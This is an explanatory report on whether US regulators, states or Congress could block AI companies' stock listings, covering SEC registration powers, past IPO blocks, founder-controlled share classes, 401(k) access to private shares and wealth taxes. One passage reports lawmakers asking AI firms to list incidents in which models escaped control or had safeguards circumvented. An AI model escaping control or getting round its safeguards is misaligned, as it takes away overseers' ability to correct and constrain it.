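Congress passed the Securities Act in 1933, after the stock market crash of 1929. President Franklin Roosevelt told Congress that the government should make sellers tell the truth about new shares, but should not appear to guarantee that the shares were sound. An early draft of the bill would have let the regulator revoke the registration of an unsound business, but Congress removed that power.

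Section 5 of the Act bars public sales until the registration statement is in effect. Under section 8(a), the statement takes effect automatically 20 days after the company files it, and an amendment normally restarts the count. Companies nearly always put a standard paragraph on the cover that postpones the effective date, which gives SEC staff time to read the document and send comments.

The staff may ask how the company counts its revenue, or why it left out a large customer. Once the staff have no more comments, the company asks the SEC to "accelerate" the statement, meaning to declare it effective at a chosen time, usually the afternoon before trading begins. The SEC publishes the comments and the company's replies at least 20 business days later, so those on Anthropic's filing were not yet due in early December.

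### Grounds for refusal

Section 8 gives the SEC two main ways to stop a registration statement. Section 8(b) lets it issue a refusal order if the document is "on its face incomplete or inaccurate in any material respect", but it must notify the company within ten days of the filing and offer a hearing. Section 8(d) lets it issue a stop order at any time if the document contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits one that investors need. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC can also issue a stop order if the company or its bankers obstruct an investigation into the filing.

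Both kinds of order last only until the company corrects the document. Suppose a company writes that it has never made a profit, expects to lose money for ten years and is selling its shares at 100 times its yearly sales. SEC staff can make it state these facts more plainly or move them nearer the front. But if they are true and nothing important is missing, there is nothing for the SEC to order the company to correct. Section 23 also makes it illegal to tell a buyer that the SEC has approved the shares.

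On the day the column appeared, Scherer argued for an SEC block, citing at least $582 billion that Anthropic had promised to five suppliers and could not cancel, which Scherer considered effectively debt. Anthropic had disclosed this figure in its amended registration statement. Scherer also objected that the 2026 results were unaudited, but SEC rules require audits only of full-year accounts, not of figures for part of a year. To get a stop order on either ground, the SEC would have to show that Anthropic had described its commitments or results misleadingly.

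Disclosure can still stop an IPO by putting buyers off. The office rental company WeWork published its registration statement in August 2019, when private investors valued it at $47 billion. The statement disclosed huge losses and that the founder had leased buildings he owned to the company. WeWork withdrew the offering at the end of September, without a stop order.

### The "public interest" test

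The SEC has more discretion over acceleration. Section 8(a) requires it to consider how much information the public has, how easily investors can understand the shares, and "the public interest and the protection of investors". *U.S. SEC Reverses Prohibition on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes these criteria as mainly concerned with full disclosure. But an SEC that wanted to stop a listing could try to read them more broadly.

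The United States has effectively blocked some IPOs before. For decades, SEC staff would not accelerate the IPO of an American company whose rules forced shareholders to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court. The staff would refer the filing to the commissioners instead, the Democratic senators Warren and Reed (2025) explained in a letter to the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins. The senators wrote that this amounted to a prohibition because it deterred companies from including an arbitration clause. The investment firm Carlyle dropped such a clause from its IPO filing in 2012 after the staff objected.

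The day after the letter, the commissioners voted three to one to end the practice, according to *SEC Revisits Mandatory Arbitration Provisions in a Policy Statement* (2025). The SEC's *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements* (2025) commits it to disregarding mandatory arbitration clauses when it decides whether to accelerate a registration statement. The SEC also changed its procedures so that a review by the commissioners no longer automatically suspends a staff decision to accelerate, according to its fact sheet *Registration Statements of Issuers with Certain Mandatory Arbitration Provisions*. A commissioner can therefore no longer pause an IPO just by asking for a review.

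The old practice is the best precedent for a broader use of the SEC's powers, because the staff objected to a term that companies had openly disclosed. However, a company could satisfy the staff by deleting one clause. If the SEC objected to the share price, the company would have to lower it, and the SEC would in effect be deciding what the shares were worth.

A company can also remove the postponing paragraph and wait out the 20 days. The travel software company Navan went public this way in October 2025, when a government shutdown had sent most SEC staff home. Anthropic filed an amendment on 17 November, so without acceleration its statement would normally have taken effect around 7 December, less than three weeks after it listed.

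Even a short delay can be costly, because share prices may fall in the meantime. Banks are also reluctant to sell shares while the SEC has unresolved objections, since investors can sue them over misstatements in the filing. Companies therefore usually make the changes the SEC's staff ask for. The SEC can use that pressure to get a clearer filing, but it can't stop a determined and truthful company from going public.

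### When states could refuse a bad investment

State regulators once had the power that Congress withheld from the SEC. Kansas passed the first broad state law on share sales in 1911. It let the bank commissioner, J. N. Dolley, reject companies whose plans seemed unfair or unlikely to give investors a decent return. Dolley claimed to have approved fewer than 100 of about 1,400 applicants. Most other states passed their own laws, and the Supreme Court upheld Ohio's in 1917.

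Under these laws, which lawyers call merit review, unless an exemption applied, a company had to register its shares in every state where it wanted to sell them. The state's officials then judged whether the terms were fair. They might object that insiders had recently paid far less for their shares than the public would, that the bankers' fees were too high or that the founders had kept too many of the votes. Some officials also compared the share price with the company's earnings. If a state objected, the company could change its terms or not sell there. Anthropic would probably have failed some of these tests, because it has made a loss in two of its three reported quarters this year and its founders control most of the votes.

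In December 1980, Massachusetts barred the sale of Apple's shares in its IPO because its officials considered them too risky. Apple was profitable and growing quickly, but the offer price of $22 was about 90 times its yearly earnings per share. The shares closed at $29 on the first day, then fell to about $11 by the summer of 1982. Massachusetts residents who bought at the offer price would have lost half their money by then, had the state allowed the sale. But each share sold in 1980 has since split into 224, which were together worth about $60,000 at the end of 2025.

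The case is harder to judge than the usual story of foolish officials suggests. Apple's shares were expensive by the ordinary measures of 1980, and most companies priced that high do not do as well as Apple did. Massachusetts was also applying a general standard, which may protect investors on average even if it excludes an occasional winner. But those few winners account for much of the return on new shares, and a regulator cannot reliably identify them in advance.

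Congress ended merit review for the largest listings with the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996. The act bars states from requiring registration of shares that are listed, or approved for listing, on the main national exchanges, and from limiting their sale on the merits. States can still prosecute fraud, and some still review the merits of smaller, unlisted offerings. So California and New York, where Klein and Glazer wanted wealth taxes to begin, could not have refused Anthropic's offering even if their regulators had thought $83 a share unreasonable.

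### Two governments that controlled share sales

The US government briefly screened new share sales during the First World War. In 1918 Congress created the Capital Issues Committee to review sales of shares and bonds worth more than $100,000. The committee had to decide whether each sale was "compatible with the national interest", which mostly meant whether the money would help the war effort or compete with it. The government wanted savings to go into war bonds and essential industries.

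The committee had no power to punish anyone who ignored it. It relied on bankers and stock exchanges to refuse offerings it had rejected, and most of them cooperated during the war. It stopped work at the end of 1918, within weeks of the armistice. Its members had seen many worthless shares on sale and urged Congress to regulate share sales permanently, but Congress did not do so until 1933. The committee is a precedent for national screening of share sales, though not for a compulsory ban, and its purpose was to direct capital rather than protect savers.

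China stopped a much larger sale outright. Ant Group, the payments and lending company that Jack Ma founded, was due to begin trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, after raising at least $34 billion in what would have been the largest IPO in history. On 24 October Ma had publicly criticised China's financial regulators. On 2 November they summoned him and Ant's executives, and published draft rules that would make online lenders put up at least 30 per cent of the money for loans they made jointly with banks. Ant was then funding only about 2 per cent of the loans it arranged. On 3 November the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, saying Ant might no longer meet its listing requirements because of the change in regulation, and Ant suspended the Hong Kong sale.

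Ant returned the investors' money and had not listed five years later. In 2023 it offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its value at the IPO price. People who had hoped to buy in 2020 may have avoided a large loss, although the regulators' own actions caused much of the fall.

The regulators had reason to worry, because Ant earned fees on loans while banks carried most of the risk. But the timing led many observers to conclude that the regulators were punishing Ma. A government with the power to stop an IPO two days before trading can use it to protect savers or to silence a critic, and outsiders may struggle to tell which. In the United States, a company can challenge a stop order in a federal appeals court.

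### What "legal measures" could mean

The column, as EconoTimes reported it, did not specify the "legal measures". Klein and Glazer addressed lawmakers, so the most natural reading is an act of Congress, but the phrase also fits several other measures.

| Measure | Who would have to act | Likely legal challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI companies' listings | Congress and the president | It punishes particular companies without a trial, or takes their owners' property |
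| Moratorium with an end date | Congress and the president | The same objections, in a weaker form |
| SEC rule allowing refusal on the merits | A majority of SEC commissioners, after public comment | Congress never gave the SEC this power |
| Stricter exchange listing rules | Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange, with SEC approval | The rules reach beyond the purposes of securities law |
| Waiting period for default retirement funds | The Labor Department, after public comment | The department has not justified the cost to savers |
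| Limits on what index publishers may include | Congress, or the SEC if it has the authority | Free speech |

Congress has wide power over interstate commerce, which includes selling shares across the country. A law that named OpenAI would be riskier than one covering every AI developer above a certain size, because the Constitution forbids Congress to punish a named person or company without a trial. But in 2024 a federal appeals court rejected that objection to the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The court found that the law protected national security and was not a punishment. Similar reasoning could support a law to protect retirement savings.

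Owners might also argue that a ban took their property without compensation. They would still hold their shares and could sell them privately, so the claim would probably fail. It would be even weaker against a moratorium, because the Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of the landowners' property.

Drafting the ban would be harder than defending it. If the law covered only IPOs, a company could still go public by listing its existing shares without raising money, or by merging with a listed company. Congress would also have to decide whether "AI company" included SpaceX, which runs an AI business, or a bank that builds its own models. The bill would need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

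The SEC can't easily impose a moratorium itself. It can suspend trading in a share for up to ten business days, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that the agency can't keep renewing a suspension without new grounds, as it had done to keep one company's shares off the market for more than a year. An SEC rule allowing it to refuse offerings on their merits would be even more vulnerable in court, because Congress deliberately left that power out of the 1933 Act. Since 2024, judges have also had to interpret unclear statutes themselves rather than defer to the agency.

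Nasdaq already has discretion to refuse a listing to protect investors, but it earns fees from the companies it admits. If it turned a company away, the New York Stock Exchange might accept that company. The SEC could try to impose the same rule on both exchanges, but in 1990 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule that barred exchanges from listing companies that reduced existing shareholders' votes. The judges held that the SEC was regulating corporate governance, which Congress had left largely to the states.

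The Labor Department has clearer authority over retirement plans, because Congress told it in 2006 to write rules on default investments. It could withdraw an employer's legal protection if the plan's default fund bought a company's shares within, say, a year of the IPO. Fund managers could comply by following an index with a waiting period, as the S&P 500 has. This would address the complaint about consent without preventing any company from listing. The present administration is moving the other way. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the department to make it easier for 401(k)s to hold private investments.

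States can't bar private employers' retirement plans from buying newly listed shares, because federal law governs those plans, but they can bar their own public pension funds from doing so. California and New York run some of the largest of these funds, and their lawmakers could take this step without Congress.

### What officials asked for

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts senator and the most senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had tried to delay an earlier listing, that of SpaceX. On 9 June, three days before SpaceX began trading, Warren (2026) asked the SEC not to accelerate the company's registration statement yet. She relied on the "public interest" language in section 8(a) and in the SEC's rule on acceleration. She pointed out that SpaceX planned to sell shares at roughly 100 times its 2025 revenue, and that Elon Musk would hold shares with ten votes each and would be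 very hard to remove as chief executive.

Warren wanted the SEC to investigate whether index funds were protecting their investors. She also wanted SpaceX to explain its valuation and governance more fully and to drop its arbitration clause. SpaceX could have met these demands and still listed, so they were much closer to the SEC's existing powers than a ban would have been. However, the SEC had already decided not to count arbitration clauses against a company.

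On behalf of the 1.8 million members of the teachers' union AFT, its president, Randi Weingarten, also asked the SEC to give the SpaceX IPO "extraordinary scrutiny." Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, questioned how SpaceX had accounted for the AI company xAI after buying it. The group was waiting for the SEC staff's comments.

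RTTNews' *Sen. Elizabeth Warren Urges SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO* reported that the SEC had not responded publicly when Warren's letter came out. The SEC let the sale go ahead on schedule, and Warren complained in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on SpaceX IPO* (2026) that "Trump's SEC greenlit an IPO with numbers analysts have called 'nonsensical.'" She had also written to the index providers about their new rules.

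On Anthropic, Warren wrote to the company instead. Her letter of 27 October to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a deadline of 3 November. According to *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, Warren asked whether Anthropic's safety controls were keeping up with its models' abilities, and how raising money from the public would affect the risks. She also asked about the spending commitments Anthropic could not cancel, and how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it.

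That last question bears directly on circular financing. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns* (2026) quotes Warren's fear that Anthropic could leave "Americans holding the bag". Klein and Glazer made much the same complaint five days later.

The letter had no legal force. A committee can issue a subpoena to compel answers, but its senior minority member can't do so alone. No public sign was found by the end of October that the letter had delayed the offering, and the sale went ahead in November. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic answered by the deadline.

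Three House Democrats, Frank Pallone, Zoe Lofgren and Jamie Raskin, wrote to Anthropic and four other companies on the same day. They asked for a list, by 11 November, of incidents in which models had escaped control or someone had got round their safeguards. They also asked to be told of any new incident within 48 hours, or 24 if it involved critical infrastructure. They did not ask Anthropic to postpone its listing. Not every politician who criticised the company thought it was too relaxed about risk. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, reports that Moreno, a Republican senator, accused Amodei of taking an "alarmist approach" to AI before the IPO.

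Warren issued another statement on 18 November, the day before trading began. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* (2026) reports that Warren and other industry critics now considered the offering a risk to the global financial system. By then the SEC had little time to act, and there is no sign that it tried to stop the sale.

No member of Congress appears to have introduced a bill to block an AI company's listing before that date. The nearest proposal was the AI Bubble Transparency Act, which Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in June. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream* (2026), the bill would direct the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury office that studies threats to the financial system, to collect data on how much financial companies stand to lose from AI. That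 could help regulators find the poorly disclosed debts behind the data centres, but it would not have delayed Anthropic's listing.

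## What changes for the public if the companies stay private

If Congress had kept Anthropic off the stock exchange, the worker from January would not have $116 of its shares in her default fund. She would still have most of her larger, indirect stake through Alphabet and Amazon, and only a small circle would have seen Anthropic's accounts. The second half of Klein and Glazer's fourth premise, that lawmakers should block such listings, depends on both what the public would lose from a block and what losses it would avoid.

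### What the public gets to know

A listed company must publish quarterly results and audited yearly accounts, and report certain major events, such as a change of chief executive, within four business days. It must also disclose what it pays its top executives and any large deals with its directors or main shareholders. The chief executive and finance chief personally certify the results and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.

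A private company doesn't have to disclose any of this to the public. Its investors can negotiate for information, but they usually have to keep it confidential. Outsiders therefore learn about OpenAI's finances mostly from its announcements and from leaks. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported in December that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, savers who had never seen OpenAI's accounts lost money on shares in its suppliers.

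Anthropic's accounts were just as hard to see until 26 October. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, citing the final prospectus, that about $70.7 billion of the company's spending commitments fall due in the twelve months after 30 September. This matters for judging whether Anthropic can pay its bills, because the amount is slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue and well above the $45 billion a year that the commitments average over two decades.

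Outsiders can also use the prospectus to trace some of the circular deals. Google paid $10 billion for shares in November's private sale, but this halved the $20 billion of further financing that Anthropic could request from it. AMD's $2.5 billion purchase also counted towards an earlier promise. So two suppliers had already agreed to provide $12.5 billion of the $26 billion raised in the private sale, subject to conditions. A third supplier, Broadcom, sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers it loans towards the cost and now owns about $1 billion more of its shares.

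Anthropic's statements about its own research matter even to people who will never own a share. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in a voluntary risk report in August that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into its products and systems. It also wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress. Yang's *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (2026) reports that on 2 November the company amended its registration statement to say that it might soon reach this threshold, although it had not judged any current model to be over it. It had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight. In another amendment eight days later, Anthropic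 said it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Anthropic might have published this information anyway, since it published the August report voluntarily. But share buyers can sue a company over a materially false registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them, which they would normally have to prove about a voluntary report. Companies write prospectuses for investors, though, and other readers may find them lacking in detail. Mowshowitz found only brief mentions of existential risk in Anthropic's prospectus and thought the company was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

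Congress could also require these reports without a listing. A private company must already file them if it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with at least 2,000 registered holders, or 500 who don't meet a legal wealth or income test. Staff who received their shares as pay do not count. Large start-ups can stay below the limit because a fund that pools hundreds of investors normally counts as one holder. A law could apply the reporting rules to every AI developer above a certain size, however few registered holders it has, and could accompany a block. EconoTimes' account of what Klein and Glazer wanted does not mention such a law.

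### Who controls a listed AI company

Shareholders can in principle vote out a company's directors, but founders often prevent this by keeping supervoting shares, which usually carry ten votes each, and selling the public shares that carry one.

Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder owns 10 of them, with ten votes each, while every other share has one vote. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6 per cent, which is normally enough to choose every director. The founder keeps this majority until the stake falls to one-eleventh of the company, about 9.1 per cent. If every share had one vote, the other shareholders could outvote the founder by nine to one.

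Elon Musk holds 85 per cent of the votes at SpaceX and is its chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman. In *Tech oligarchs hack the firm, gain near-total authority*, the historian Quinn Slobodian (2026) points out that in practice only Musk can remove himself from these roles. Slobodian adds that SpaceX does not need a majority of independent directors, because exchange rules exempt a company when one person or group holds more than half the votes. In 2024, Musk also moved the company's legal home from Delaware to Texas, where the law makes it harder for shareholders to sue.

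Anthropic's arrangement is stranger. It has five classes of share, and sold only Class A to the public.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
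| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Unlike ten-vote shares, the Class F share gives the founders control that does not depend on the size of their stake. Each founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still have a say in how the Class F share votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. It disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. In the registration statement, Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote.

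However, the founders can elect only three directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and appoint their own successors. Their job is to help the company balance profit against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. When the prospectus came out, one of the trust's five seats was vacant. The four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

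In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, calls Anthropic's trust arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier also found no explicit statement in the prospectus of who would decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

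Slobodian sees a company like SpaceX as a private firm financed with public capital. In *Here's a Way to Stop Silicon Valley Megalomania*, Cooper (2026) uses Meta as a warning. Mark Zuckerberg owns 14 per cent of its shares but has 61 per cent of the votes, so other shareholders couldn't stop him from spending some $80 billion on virtual worlds that few people wanted. Cooper would ban such share structures or, preferably, tax them heavily. Founders who want complete control could keep their companies private. The objection also comes from outside the left. In *Anthropic's IPO Rush Runs on Narrative, Not Numbers*, Brannon (2026) of the Jack Kemp Foundation complained that the people taking the economic risk would have the least say over strategy.

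Founders usually reply that they need protection from investors who want quick profits. When Google listed in 2004, Larry Page and Sergey Brin told buyers that the founders' extra votes would let them plan for the long term. Anthropic's founders also wanted some insulation from outside shareholders, according to people who spoke to Weinberg and Pau (2026) for *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The argument is stronger for a company that says it may hold back a dangerous model, because delay reduces revenue and shareholders who could replace the board might not accept that. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, accepts that founder control could protect long-term research but points out that it leaves decisions about safety and access to very few people.

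Investors have done fairly well under these structures. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Supervoting shares may not be the cause, because founders of the most promising companies are the most likely to persuade investors to accept them. Good returns also don't address the objection that these structures concentrate power.

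Blocking the listings would not give the public any votes either. It would stop the founders from raising money from people they don't answer to, which is Cooper's point, but they would still run the companies. Anthropic's founders might have had less formal control without the listing, because the company created the Class F share for the IPO and the trust had been able to elect most of the board since February. They could still have asked private investors to approve something similar.

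Equal votes would not obviously mean public oversight either. The worker's fund manager votes the shares in her default fund. If every Anthropic share carried one vote, the largest blocks after the offering would have belonged to Amazon, with 14.6 per cent, and Google, with 13.4 per cent, each of which held more than the seven founders combined. Campaigners against the power of large technology companies would be unlikely to welcome that result.

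OpenAI, which is unlisted, already answers to a public official on some points. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, although it owns only about a quarter of the company. A safety committee within the foundation can halt the release of a model. These powers may prove weak, since many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Staff and investors also got Sam Altman back within days when OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023. Even so, the agreement is closer to public oversight than a Class A shareholder's vote is, and a government could ask for such terms whether or not a company was listed.

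### Who received the growth before the listing

Private companies may sell shares to institutions and to "accredited" investors. An individual generally qualifies with a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home, or an income above $200,000 a year. Most Americans meet neither test, so they can usually buy into a successful start-up only once it lists.

Companies used to list early. Amazon listed in 1997 at a value of about $440 million, and nearly all its growth came afterwards. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* puts Anthropic's value at around $4 billion in September 2023. Three years later, it was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, about 375 times as much. Early investors made less than that on each dollar because the company kept issuing new shares, but their gains were still enormous. Someone who bought at the offer price made 45 per cent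 in roughly the first two weeks after the IPO.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to the registration statement cited in Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026).

Most of the gain in Anthropic's value went to Amazon, Google, the founders, staff and venture funds. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 owing its customers billions of dollars, was an early owner but missed that gain. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, FTX's administrators sold its stake of roughly 8 per cent to institutions in 2024 for $884 million. Even if later share issues had cut that stake to 4 per cent, it would have been worth $60 billion at the offer price.

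Some ordinary people did benefit. Ontario's teachers' pension fund invested in Anthropic in 2025, and anyone with an index fund gained through Alphabet and Amazon. But blocking the listings would protect savers only if the shares did badly. If OpenAI stays private and prospers, its existing owners and a few new institutions will receive all of the direct gain. This is a problem for Klein and Glazer, who object to the concentration of wealth.

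Blocking the listings would not stop insiders from cashing out. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of their shares to investment firms. Such sales could continue, with institutions as the buyers instead of workers' index funds. That would address the concern about risk to savers but leave insiders' fortunes intact. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss What Anthropic’s IPO Means for the Economy* (2026) includes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the public to own part of the companies among its alternatives. This would share the gains without anyone having to buy shares.

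### Private shares in a 401(k)

Savers may soon own shares in AI companies through their 401(k) retirement plans, even if those companies stay private. On 7 August 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14330, on giving 401(k) savers access to "alternative" assets, which include private companies, property and cryptocurrency. Employers had mostly avoided these assets, though no law banned them from 401(k)s, because they feared workers would sue over high fees or poor returns.

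The Labor Department responded in March with a proposed rule, *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026). It would give employers a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection if they follow a set procedure when choosing a fund for the menu. They would have to consider the fund's performance, fees, valuation and complexity, how easily savers could get their money out, and what to compare its returns with. The proposal also covers ready-made mixes that include alternative assets, so a target-date fund could hold private shares, and workers who had never made a choice would own them.

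The proposal drew thousands of comments. A final version reached the White House for review on 5 November, according to *The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026). The department had not released the text by 9 November, so the six factors may have changed.

Suppose a target-date fund put 5 per cent of its money into private companies, and OpenAI made up 4 per cent of that portion. A saver with $100,000 would have $200 in OpenAI, more than the worker had in Anthropic in early December. These percentages are invented but not unreasonably high. The saver would have no more say than with an index fund, and much less information. A listed share has a new price every second, while a fund manager may estimate the value of a private one only every few months. Listed shares are also far easier to sell, and private funds usually charge much higher fees.

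Supporters think the returns justify this. Randall (2026) reports in *Private market allocations in 401(k) plans can lift retirement outcomes* that a modest holding of private equity raised retirement wealth by 13 per cent in a model built by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. The institute cautioned that the way a fund changes its mix of assets as savers age might matter more. Such results also depend heavily on the assumed returns and fees, and many private equity funds buy mature businesses, which are quite unlike OpenAI.

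Employers are curious about adding alternatives to workplace plans but not yet committed. In a survey by the research firm Escalent, 44 per cent of those running the plans wanted to know more (Randall, 2026, *Alternatives gain traction in 401(k) plans as DOL rules open the door*). In November the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in *401(k) Plan Investments* that little was known about how much private equity 401(k)s already held.

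A block that covers only listings would close the route through which savers can buy AI shares with published accounts, a daily price and very low fees, just as the government was opening another route that has none of these. This is the block's most serious practical flaw. To protect workers, Congress would have to close both routes.

### What a block would do to AI shares

In early November, AI shares and bonds had been falling for weeks, and investors were watching Anthropic's offering as a test of confidence. Matt Scherer (2026), who wanted the SEC to stop the offering, considered what would happen if it failed in *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street*. Scherer accepted that a lasting loss of confidence in AI would threaten tens of trillions of dollars in stocks, bonds and other assets, so a successful IPO might look like the lesser evil. But Scherer thought it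 would restore confidence only for a time, without repairing the industry's finances, and would meanwhile move risk from Silicon Valley and Wall Street to ordinary people.

Scherer saw three weak points: the companies that build the leading models, the firms that rent out AI chips, and the software company Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centres. All three had shown strain that autumn. Oracle warned that a flagship data centre would be late. Firmus, an Australian chip-rental firm, had to abandon a listing at $30 billion, more than 500 times its yearly revenue. The price of insurance against default then implied a 60 per cent chance that its American rival CoreWeave would default within five years. Scherer wrote that Anthropic's revenue had "slowed to a crawl" over the summer. Its third-quarter revenue was nearly 50 per cent higher than the previous quarter's, though growth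 could still have slowed sharply during those three months.

The offering succeeded, but it did not support the market for long. The S&P 500 was in a correction the next day. *Heads they win. Tails you lose* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that two days after the offering, stocks worldwide were heading for their longest losing streak in three years. A failed offering might have caused a steeper fall, so the decline doesn't refute Scherer. The claim about ordinary people is easier to test. For a worker in a default fund, the listing adds about $23 to the loss from a 30 per cent fall in AI shares. People who bought Anthropic shares directly exposed themselves to far larger losses.

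A block imposed by Congress could cause AI-related shares to fall. On the same assumptions as before, the worker has about $21,600 in these shares. If they dropped by just over half a per cent, she would lose the equivalent of her whole direct stake in Anthropic. Scherer thinks they will fall anyway, and that it would be better if this happened before the public owns more of them. But the public already owns most of the shares that would fall, and nobody knows when the fall will come.

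A block would leave OpenAI more exposed than Anthropic. Without the public offering, Anthropic would have missed out on about $91 billion. But it had $131 billion in hand at the end of June and could still have sold shares privately, so it could probably have met the next year's bills. According to Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026), OpenAI raised $122 billion privately in March at a valuation of $852 billion, which shows how much money is available without a listing. But it has since struggled to raise a sixth of that sum. If it could not list, it could cut its spending on data centres, borrow more, or accept harsher terms from a company such as Microsoft or from a foreign government's investment fund.

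Some supporters of a block would welcome slower spending but might object to the effect on competition. Google and Meta pay for their AI research largely from the profits of businesses that listed long ago, and SpaceX has already raised its money. A ban on new listings would leave all three free to continue while holding back their independent rivals.

Slobodian gives a different reason to worry about very large listings, arguing that once so many people's savings depend on a company like SpaceX, the government can be expected to rescue it. Taxpayers would then share the risk with savers. The precedents are mixed. In 2009 the US government rescued General Motors, whose shares were in index funds across the country, but the old shareholders lost almost everything. Governments have more often stepped in to protect a company's lenders, suppliers and workers, and OpenAI will have plenty of all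 three whether or not it lists.

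## Taxing billionaires' shares

Klein and Glazer's fifth premise is that governments should respond to concentrated wealth with wealth taxes, starting in California and New York. Blocking the listings would leave OpenAI's owners with the same shares, so their case addresses the fortunes themselves through the tax. California's voters rejected such a tax the day after the column appeared, and New York's constitution makes one hard to pass.

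### How share wealth escapes income tax

In the United States, people owe income tax on a rise in the value of their shares only when they sell. Until then the rise is an unrealised gain, and it can grow untaxed for decades. The rule is practical because a sale fixes the size of the gain and gives the owner cash to pay the tax. It especially favours founders, who usually paid almost nothing for their shares, so nearly all their wealth is gain.

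Owners who want money without selling their shares can borrow against them. A loan isn't income, because the borrower has to repay it. When the owner dies, tax law treats the heirs as if they had bought the shares at that day's price. The heirs can then sell, repay the loan and owe no income tax on what the shares gained during the owner's life.

In *As billionaires debate California's wealth tax, a tech investor suggests other ways*, Ma (2026) reports that the investor David Friedberg described this strategy as "buy, borrow, die". Friedberg opposed California's wealth tax and would instead charge capital gains tax when people borrow against shares they have never paid tax on. His tax would probably miss most of the untaxed wealth. Using survey data from 2004 to 2022, Edward Fox and Zachary Liscow found that the richest 1 per cent borrowed little compared with their unrealised gains. Many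 of them can live on their salaries, dividends and occasional asset sales without borrowing against the rest.

Estimates of billionaires' tax rates vary widely. *Billionaires Are the Symptom, Not the Disease* (Marquis, 2026) gives the 25 richest Americans a "true tax rate" of 3.4 per cent, which is their federal income tax as a share of the growth in their wealth, including unrealised gains. The California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, which includes the rejected tax, cites a study that puts billionaires' rate at 24 per cent and the average taxpayer's at 30. That study counts all taxes, including those paid by billionaires' companies, and measures income by company profits rather than share prices. Whether billionaires pay somewhat less than other people or almost nothing therefore depends on whether a rise in a share price counts as income.

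### A $10 billion stake under four treatments

Suppose a founder in California paid almost nothing for shares now worth $10 billion, and the price rises by 7 per cent a year. The top federal and state tax rates on a sale total 37.1 per cent. In the last two rows below, the founder sells shares at the start of the year to pay the wealth tax, and a few more to pay the income tax on those sales.

| Treatment | Tax in the first year | Holding after ten years |
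|---|---|---|
| No sale | None | $19.7bn |
| Sale of everything, with the proceeds reinvested | $3.71bn | $12.4bn |
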